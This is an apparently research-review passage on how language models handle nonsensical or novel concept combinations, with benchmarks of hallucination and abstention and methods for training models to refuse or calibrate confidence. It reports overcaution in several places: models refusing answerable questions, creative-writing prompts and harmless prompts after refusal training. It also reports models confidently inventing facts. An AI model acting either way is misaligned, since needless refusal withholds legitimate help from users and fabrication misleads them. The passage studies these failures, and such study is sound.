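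Length may explain part of the effect of reasoning. With more reasoning, Claude models wrote slightly shorter replies and other models wrote longer ones, and the grading instructions penalize replies in which the answer outweighs the objection. Across the 25 pairs, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for only about 14% of the variation. One example in the critique seems to support Arena's view. Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question outright without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and drew on several fields to answer it. The quoted passage from the second reply does not challenge the premise, although Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in that reply.

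The choice of judges does not explain the lead of Anthropic's models either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them slightly more strictly than the other two judges did, while GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models noticeably more generously. It is reasonable to grade the response the user sees, as Ashita Orbis also concedes. Someone who asks about an invented medical procedure and receives detailed instructions is no safer if the model had doubts it did not express.

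A more serious limitation here is that all 100 questions are nonsense. The set has no strange but valid questions as controls, such as how many micrograms of lansoprazole make half a grain. Suppose two models each reject 91 of the 100 questions, but one would also reject 2 out of 100 odd but sensible questions and the other would reject 60. Their scores on this test would be identical, although the second model would be close to useless for unusual requests.

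One MIRROR experiment gave each of 16 models 110 tasks with a flawed premise and 110 well-formed ones. Wang defines the detection rate as the share of flawed tasks that a model flags, so a model that flagged all 220 tasks would score 100%. Ten models scored 100%, including the small Llama 3.2 3B, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. Results this extreme look more like habits of objecting or complying than differences in skill.

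A model can reject a nonsensical question without detecting that the combination is new. It may have enough information about company law to work out that "fiduciary intensity" is not measurable, or it may have learned to reject a certain kind of jargon. A model that fails the test may still have detected a problem, since some models answer despite internal signals that the question is impossible. Even a perfect detector of nonsense would not flag the question about lansoprazole and ceftriaxone, because that question makes sense.

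### Invented concepts, false relations and recombined names

Some nonsensical questions contain an invented name, while others join real things in a false relation. In the medical examples, asking about the nonexistent drug tarvolexin is the first kind, and asking for lansoprazole's blood group is the second. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes both kinds in its benchmark, UnknownBench. The unanswerable questions contain nonexistent concepts or false premises, and the benchmark also has answerable questions, which can expose a model that declines everything. Researchers have since used UnknownBench to score models they trained to abstain.

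Liu and colleagues found that models often failed to express uncertainty about questions outside their knowledge, and that the uncertainty they did express did not always match their confidence in the answer. Those models are now old, but the design is still useful because a model may notice an invented name simply as unfamiliar, but can spot a false relation only by using what it knows about the things involved. It may fail to use that knowledge. Tan, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *UAQFact* that models did not consistently handle unanswerable questions well even when they had stored the relevant facts, and that they could not make full use of facts supplied from outside.

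In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented names on a much larger scale by recombining parts of real ones. They took medical, scientific and legal terms, replaced about half of the words in each, and did something similar with the names of events, places and creative works. Some of the invented names consist of real words, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash". Others contain blends such as "entermolecule", which resemble unfamiliar topics more than new combinations of familiar concepts.

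They then searched Dolma for each name in four styles of capitalization and discarded every name that occurred even once, which left 62,411 names. OLMo-7B, one of the models they tested, was trained on that same version of Dolma, so the exact names are known to be absent from its original training text. For the other 22 models, their absence is only presumed.

An exact-word search like this one can miss a familiar idea, such as dermatitis caused by the drug levamisole. In further checks on part of the collection, web searches suggested that 4.6% of the names do exist, and 6.9% had variants that occur in the corpus. Removing these did not change the main findings.

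The researchers counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination, and an AI model did the judging. The rate depended heavily on how they asked. The table gives results for a subset of about 1,000 terms:

| Model | Failed to abstain when asked whether the term exists | Failed to abstain when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 9% | 67% |
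| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Most models usually rejected or doubted the terms when asked directly whether they existed. The same models explained the terms far more often when the question assumed they were real. So a model can have enough information to doubt a term and still not use it unless the user raises the possibility that the term isn't real. The wording may explain part of the gap, because asking whether something exists already invites doubt.

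Some of the explanations may also have been reasonable. Someone who knows what levamisole and dermatitis are can work out that "levamisole dermatitis" would probably mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole. A model that gives this definition without a warning is counted as hallucinating, but if it breaks the term down and offers the result as a guess, it is counted as abstaining. Inventing the date and place of a Delta Air train crash is a clearer failure, because those details can't be worked out from the meanings of the words. Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York.

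Unlike BullshitBench, Jung and Gonen's study includes real concepts as controls, with names that are either common (at least 500 occurrences in Dolma) or rare (at most 15). Many models abstained much more on invented names than on common ones, so they were not refusing everything. But the models that abstained most on invented names, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common ones.

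Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented names correlated much more strongly with rates on rare real names (0.78) than with rates on common names (0.31). The models seem to react mainly to how unfamiliar a name is, whether or not it refers to anything. The comparison doesn't show whether they react to the combination of words, because the individual words in an invented name may be rarer than those in a common one. If so, a detector that only added up the rarity of each word could produce the same pattern.

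Neither size nor reasoning reliably solved the problem. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms when asked for their meaning, about twice as many as the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained to reason explained more of the terms than most others did, which fits the results from BullshitBench. But GPT-OSS-20B explained fewer at its medium reasoning level (41%) than at its low one (55%). This improvement is uncertain because the medium level also left more replies unfinished, and the researchers had to exclude those.

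The researchers inspected 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that about 17% still contained false information. For instance, a reply from Qwen 3 8B correctly stated that the Delta Air train crash did not appear to be a well-documented event, but then described a related incident that the researchers marked as invented.

### Forced and sensible combinations of distant concepts

If models had difficulty with unusual pairs in general, any two concepts that rarely meet should cause trouble. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, tried to separate the distance between two concepts from the way a question joins them. Three prompts of about 30 tokens each put the idea to the test:

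| Prompt | Request |
|---|---|
| Forced fusion | Help to develop a scientific method of prediction that merges the periodic table with tarot cards |
| Same concepts, not fused | Compare the periodic table and tarot from a theoretical point of view |
| Sensible fusion | List the technical factors that matter when aperiodic tilings (patterns that never repeat exactly) are part of traditional crafts |

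OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies from 0, for entirely factual, to 10, for pure speculation. Replies to the forced fusion scored clearly higher than replies about the same two concepts kept apart, and replies to the sensible fusion scored lowest. Combining distant concepts therefore need not lead to a speculative answer when a sensible link between them exists.

The six models also differed in their responses to the forced fusion. DeepSeek-R1 suggested matching elements to tarot cards by atomic number, and a typical reply scored 9. GPT-4o called the idea fascinating and scored 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro objected that science does not recognise or test the mechanisms of tarot, and its replies scored 2 or 3. Reasoning made no consistent difference, since DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the ordinary DeepSeek model but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

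The experiment is too small to support a general rule. Each condition has one wording, and the prompts differ in more than the fusion. One invites speculation by asking for a new theory, while another asks only for a comparison. The sensible fusion changes both the concepts and the task. For each model, the 15 scores for the forced fusion come from only three replies, each scored five times, and the comparison between prompts used two replies per condition. Counting repeated scores of one reply as separate observations makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are.

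The scores also measure how speculative a reply is, not whether the model noticed an unusual pairing. A model might handle tilings and crafts well because it recognises the combination as new and reasons carefully about it, or because its training data already include decorative tilings. Sato did not check the training data for either pair.

### New combinations that turned out to make sense

Models also produce valid combinations that they are unlikely to have learned. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 concepts that each join an idea from communications engineering with one from AI, all from papers published in 2024 or later. They split each concept into its two ideas and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, to invent and define a concept for each of the 400 possible pairings of a communications idea with an AI idea. GPT-4o judged 17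 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's concepts for the 20 original pairings (85%) to be consistent with the published ones.

The dates give a better reason to presume novelty than most tests of released models offer, but researchers may have described a similar idea under another name before 2021. With only 20 concepts, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 62% to 97%.

The experiment made the task much easier than scientific discovery. Yan and colleagues already knew which parents belonged together, so the model did not have to find a promising pair. A name made from both parents may leave few plausible definitions, and the three failures matched the published concepts by name but differed in the details. The researchers did not report how often GPT-4o, the judge, would accept a definition paired with the wrong published concept, so lenient judging could account for part of the 85%.

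The same paper reports less favorable ratings from humans. Eight of the researchers rated 360 concepts that newer models had produced in other trials, and each concept received three ratings. They judged 81 to be highly novel, but only 17 of those (21%) to be plausible too. One success was "Neural MIMO Networks", which applies the parallel channels of a multi-antenna system to the layers of a neural network. One failure was a type of code that supposedly uses quantum entanglement to correct errors instantly, which is physically impossible. Both combine real technical terms from different fields, and the models presented both as new concepts.

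The instructions in these trials required a new concept, so producing one is no evidence that a model detected the novelty by itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given no option to reject a pairing, and it defined all 400. GPT-4o rated the 383 definitions that matched no published concept at an average of 3.23 out of 4 for plausibility, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such automatic scores vary little and do not reliably separate plausible ideas from implausible ones. Still, a model that refused every pairing missing from its training data would have missed all 17 recovered concepts, assuming they were new to it.

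## Training models to abstain without refusing too much

Released models often give wrong answers when they could abstain, so developers have tried to train them to abstain. How readily a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than zero only if

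*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

When *c* is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. When *c* is 9, which might suit questions about drug interactions, it should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Novelty does not appear in this rule, and it is a poor substitute for *p*. Suppose a model would answer 210 of 300 new combinations correctly. Refusing all 300 prevents 90 errors but loses 210 good answers. Now suppose a detector tries to predict failure instead. It flags 70 of the 90 questions that the model would get wrong, and 30 of the 210 that it would get right. The last three columns give the total score for different costs of an error:

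| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 210 | 90 | 120 | −60 | −600 |
| Refuse every new combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse when the detector predicts failure | 180 | 20 | 160 | 120 | 0 |

Refusing every new combination scores higher than answering them all when the penalty for an error, *c*, is more than 210/90, or about 2.3 points. The failure detector scores higher than both policies when *c* is 1 or 3. When *c* is 9, it only ties with refusing them all, because 180 of the 200 remaining answers are right, and 90% is the break-even accuracy at that penalty. Novelty can still be a useful input to such a detector if the model fails more often on new combinations than on familiar ones.

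The rule also works only if the confidence estimate is accurate for new combinations. The model in the earlier example was well calibrated overall, but on new drug pairs its confidence was 80% and only about 20% of its answers were right. With *c* = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the model would answer these questions and lose an average of 2.2 points on each.

### Refusal-aware fine-tuning

One way to teach abstention is to build training examples from the model's own mistakes. R-Tuning, published in 2024, runs the model once on each question in a training set. It keeps the correct answer for questions the model gets right and replaces the answer with "I don't know" for those it gets wrong, then fine-tunes the model on both groups. A related method samples several replies to each question and sets the training target according to how many are right.

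Training models to abstain reduces errors but can also make them refuse many questions they could answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 45% to 29%. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, they attribute this over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the labels.

A static conflict arises when two questions have nearly the same hidden state in the model but opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues measure how many "I don't know" questions have a hidden state very close to that of a question that keeps its answer, for example with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Suppose a model answers correctly when asked how lansoprazole interacts with one antibiotic, but not when asked about ceftriaxone. The two questions differ only in the antibiotic's name, but training pushes the model to answer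 one and refuse the other. If their hidden states are too similar, the model may learn to refuse both. New combinations are probably prone to this problem because they use the same parts as familiar ones, although Zhu and colleagues did not test that.

A dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, while the labels stay fixed. In a trial run, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well. The probability it assigned to the right answer then rose for 69% of the multiple-choice questions on which it had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, the share of right answers rose for only 12% to 23% of the questions with a low initial score. A rise doesn't mean the model now answers the question correctly, so the share of labels that became wrong is smaller than these percentages.

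Their remedy, CRaFT, first drops the wrongly answered questions on which the model improved in the trial run. Among the questions the model got right, it keeps those answered with the most certainty. Among those it got wrong, it assigns "I don't know" only to those answered with the least certainty. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which abstained on the rest:

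| Test | Before training (right / wrong) | Labels from correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC science questions (not used in training) | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions (not used in training) | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

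Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, but it lost more correct answers than the older method on three of the four tests. However, it also avoided more errors. The training data for both methods contained four refusals for every ordinary answer, which may itself encourage refusal.

The last row is the most discouraging. Before training, the model answered 40.3% of Natural Questions correctly. After CRaFT, it abstained on more than half of them and got only 40.9% of the rest right. Abstaining at random would have done about as well, so on this test the training taught the model to refuse more often but not which questions to refuse.

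Whether the training is worthwhile also depends on *c*. Zhu and colleagues use the same rule, the rate of right answers minus *c* times the rate of wrong answers, and set *c* to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers so that the original model scores zero. On TriviaQA that makes *c* about 2, and the CRaFT model scores well above zero. With *c* = 1, the original model would score 33.6 points per 100 questions and the CRaFT model 32.6. With *c* = 3, they would score −32.8 and 10.8.

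These are ordinary exam and trivia questions, and the researchers did not withhold any combinations from the model's training.

### Confident errors that training barely reaches

CRaFT leaves the model's most confident errors out of its refusal examples, but including them may not help much. Cheang and colleagues distinguished associated hallucinations, which draw on a strong association with the name in the question, from unassociated ones, and tried to train LLaMA-3-8B to refuse each kind. In each run they used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged, and 1,000 that it had answered wrongly, with refusals replacing the answers. They then tested the model on 200 other questions of each type.

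After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of the test questions that had produced such errors. It refused only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had originally answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model refused only 33% of the questions that had produced them and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

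Cheang and colleagues think the difference arises because hidden states for unassociated errors share the pattern, while those for associated errors lack it. The training made only one pass through the examples and updated only a small set of added parameters, so a longer run might do better.

Even so, the first version of the training could be worth using. Most of LLaMA's original answers were unassociated hallucinations. If the refusal rates held across all the original answers, the model would avoid about 6,400 errors and lose about 1,000 correct answers, a ratio of about six to one. For the most popular subjects, the ratio would be only about two to one at the same refusal rates, because the model is right more often and associated errors are more common. This estimate is rough because refusal rates probably vary with popularity.

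The questions asked for people's parents, spouses and birth dates, and the researchers did not check which facts the training text contained. The 33% figure is more relevant to unstudied drug pairs if errors about them come from strong associations with one of the drugs. If those errors are closer to blind guesses, refusal training might work nearly as well as it did on unassociated errors.

### Refusing a combination that someone has named

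A developer could specify which combinations a model should refuse, rather than rely on the model to know which ones it hasn't learned. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) tested how precisely models can follow such a specification. Its benchmark, SELECT, contains 394 single concepts from a knowledge graph (a database of how things are related) and 156 combinations of them. The concepts are harmless, so earlier safety training doesn't affect the results.

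A model told to abstain from questions about "water bodies in England" should also refuse questions about rivers in London, a narrower case. It should still answer questions about water bodies in Africa or about England in general. Vasisht and colleagues call the first requirement generalization and the second specificity. When the topic is a combination of concepts, they measure specificity on neighbouring and broader combinations, so the score does not directly show whether the model still answers questions about each concept alone.

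They compared five techniques:

- Plain prompting instructs the model not to answer questions about the topic.
- Prompting with examples adds six sample questions and asks the model to reason about whether each new question falls under the topic.
- Activation steering compares the question's hidden state with a direction computed from questions about the topic. If they are similar enough, it adds a second direction that makes the model refuse.
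- Fine-tuning trains the model on refusals for the topic and normal answers for everything else.
- Preference training continues from the fine-tuned model, using pairs of replies in which one is marked as better.

The table averages their results for the four open models on which they tried all five techniques:

| Technique | Refuses the named combination | Refuses narrower cases | Answers neighbouring and broader combinations | Same measure for single concepts |
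|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 75% | 65% | 63% | 79% |
| Prompting with examples | 85% | 75% | 54% | 67% |
| Activation steering | 88% | 73% | 64% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 90% | 48% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning plus preference training | 61% | 60% | 69% | 85% |

Every technique was less specific for combinations than for single concepts. Fine-tuning was best at making models refuse narrower cases, but it also made them refuse more than half of the questions about neighbouring and broader combinations. Steering best balanced refusing the narrower cases with answering those other questions. If a model were trained to abstain on one drug pair that includes lansoprazole, a similar lack of specificity would make it refuse questions about lansoprazole with other, well-studied drugs.

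The averages combine very different results from different models. When prompted with examples, the small Gemma-2 2B refused 99% of questions about the named combination but answered only 8% of those about its neighbours. GPT-4o refused 96% of questions about the combination and answered 75.5% of those about its neighbours. More capable models may be much better at refusing only the named combination, and all of the models tested are now old.

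Vasisht and colleagues always named the topic or gave examples of it, so the models did not have to discover any gap in their knowledge. Combinations such as "books about people" must also be common in any large training set. SELECT shows that refusing one combination without affecting similar ones is difficult even when the model receives a description of the target. A model would face the same difficulty if it also had to find the target itself.

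### Training only on facts the model knows

Ordinary fine-tuning may teach models to guess. If an example answer contains facts the model has not learned, the model can imitate it only by making claims it has no basis for. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes such facts from the examples.

The Recall Rewrite method splits each example answer into separate claims. Another model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. A rewriting model then deletes the unknown claims. If too little remains, it can replace the answer with a refusal.

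The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 example conversations, with and without this step, and asked both versions to describe 500 people and 500 assorted entities. They checked the claims in the replies against Wikipedia or web searches. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from their percentages:

| Task | Training | Replies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
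| Biographies | Standard | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| Assorted entities | Standard | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,460 |
| Assorted entities | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,160 |

On biographies, the method avoided almost three unsupported claims for every supported claim it lost. On the assorted entities, which the model knew more about, it lost about one and a half supported claims for every unsupported one it avoided. The method is therefore worthwhile on biographies if avoiding an unsupported claim is worth more than about 0.36 times as much as keeping a supported one. On the assorted entities, that threshold rises to about 1.5 times.

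A further experiment supports the idea that unknown facts in the examples encourage guessing. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals among the example answers. They varied the share of factual claims in the other answers that the model already knew. The version trained with 100% known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the version with 50% and 4 for the version with none. The other answers also differed somewhat in length, which the researchers did not control.

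They also tested the method on UnknownBench, the collection of answerable and unanswerable questions described earlier. The numbers of answerable questions refused follow from the reported precision and recall:

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused (standard → Recall Rewrite) | Answerable questions refused (standard → Recall Rewrite) |
|---|---|---|
| False relation between things | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
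| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with an invented word inserted | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Of the three kinds of question, those with a false premise are the closest to invalid combinations, and the method helped least with them. Correct refusals rose by 7.5 percentage points, but refusals of answerable questions rose by 11. For invented concepts, which are unfamiliar topics, correct refusals rose more than refusals of answerable questions. Checking whether a model can recall single facts may be better for teaching it to recognize unfamiliar names than for teaching it to recognize false links between familiar things.

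The model's general abilities declined only slightly, but it refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing. This is a concern for new combinations because creative requests often combine things in ways nobody has tried. Becker and colleagues' factual tests each asked about a single person or thing, and the researchers did not test combinations withheld from training.

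### Rewards for accurate confidence

Standard reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing can therefore raise the score but never lower it, and Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for hallucination. Developers could instead subtract *c* points for a wrong answer and still give 0 for abstaining. Abstaining would then earn more than answering whenever the chance of being right was below *c*/(1 + *c*). Zhu and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step for refusal training, but it would still depend on the model having some signal that separates its likely failures from its successes.

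Another option is to reward accurate confidence and leave the decision about when to abstain to the developer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. The target for the first number is the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each number earns

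1 − (stated confidence − target)²

This rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 after answering scores 0.79 on average, while stating 0.95 scores only 0.73. The model also receives a separate reward for right answers, because otherwise it could score well by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

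Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and other subjects. The table compares standard reinforcement learning with CALIBER for the larger model. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy within groups of answers sorted by confidence. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

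| Test | Calibration error (standard → CALIBER) | AUROC (standard → CALIBER) | Accuracy (standard → CALIBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.162 → 0.022 | 0.53 → 0.80 | 83.3% → 81.7% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 0.400 → 0.025 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 59.9% → 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.418 → 0.111 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 57.4% → 57.0% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.942 → 0.399 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 5.1% → 4.9% |

The improvement carried over from mathematics to trivia, and accuracy fell by less than two points on every test. Much of the improvement comes from rewarding accurate confidence in any form, since an existing method in which the model gives only one number after its answer did almost as well on mathematics, with a calibration error of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.81. The smaller CALIBER model's results on GPQA show why both measures matter. Its calibration error was fairly low at 0.093, but its AUROC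 was 0.585, so its confidence was of little use for deciding which questions to answer.

The weakest result is on SimpleQA, where the larger model answered only about 5% of questions correctly and its confidence was still off by 40 points on average. When a combination of concepts has to be learned as a separate fact, questions about it are probably more like these obscure questions than like mathematics, because a model cannot supply a missing fact by reasoning. Finlay and colleagues did not let the models abstain, so they did not measure how many errors abstaining would prevent or how many correct answers it would lose. They also did not test combinations withheld from training.

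### When reasoning training makes abstention rarer

Training that improves a model's answers can also make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises or ask about unsolved problems or matters of opinion.

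Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects developers had trained them to reason about. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on solvable problems and generally reduced abstention further. In Tülu 3, a series of models released after each stage of training, the stage that rewarded correct answers also reduced abstention.

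When the models abstained, they usually had good reason to, so their main problem on this benchmark was answering too often. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

The evidence for the 24% drop comes from only two pairs of models, both from 2024 or early 2025, scored by an automatic judge that was 88% accurate. In newer results from BullshitBench, more reasoning helped some developers' models and hurt others', so the effect probably depends on how a developer trains reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem has no solution but fail to abstain, and proposes a method to correct this. If they do recognize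 this, training could use that existing signal, at least for unsolvable problems.

AbstentionBench does not separate new combinations of familiar concepts from other unanswerable questions. Most of its questions are unanswerable because the prompt lacks information or has a false premise. A model can sometimes notice either problem from the question itself, but it can't notice a missing fact about two drugs that way.

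### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the two kinds of training can interfere with each other. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three models to refuse questions they couldn't answer, using CRaFT, and to refuse harmful requests, using a method that also tries to prevent needless refusals. They compared different orders of training. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are in percentages, and the last column shows refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous:

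| Training | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 63.1 | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 51.6 | 8.7 | 59.6 |
| Safety refusals only | 48.5 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 | 8.3 | 74.8 |
| Both mixed together | 37.9 | 14.2 | 16.0 |

Safety training alone lowered Llama's share of correct trivia answers by 14.6 points and prevented almost no errors, even though the trivia questions were unrelated to harm. Training on knowledge refusals alone more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts. These refusals also rose in Qwen2.5, from 35% to 55%, but fell in Gemma-2, from 83% to 69%. In all three models, teaching knowledge refusals first and safety second gave the best overall balance. The safety results call for some caution because the original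 Llama model refused every dangerous prompt in one test but only 21% in another.

The models' internal activity suggests why the two kinds of refusal interfere with each other. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: one that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an acceptable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for the refused and acceptable prompts. At the layer where these two differences were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Training that strengthens what the two kinds of refusal share could easily affect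 both.

This seems to contradict Du and Hu, who found almost no overlap between the direction for impossible questions and the one for safety refusals. But Du and Hu's direction mostly reflects that a question is impossible, whether or not the model objects. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all their models refused or accepted as intended, so their direction also reflects the decision to refuse. A model could have a separate way of recognizing impossible questions and still use largely the same mechanism for every refusal.

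The knowledge refusals in these experiments concern fictional, nonexistent or unverifiable things, such as the phone number of an invented person, so most involve unfamiliar topics in the sense used here. Son and colleagues did not test whether a model relies on the same shared direction when it refuses a question about two familiar drugs, or whether training it to refuse such questions would make it refuse harmless requests more often.
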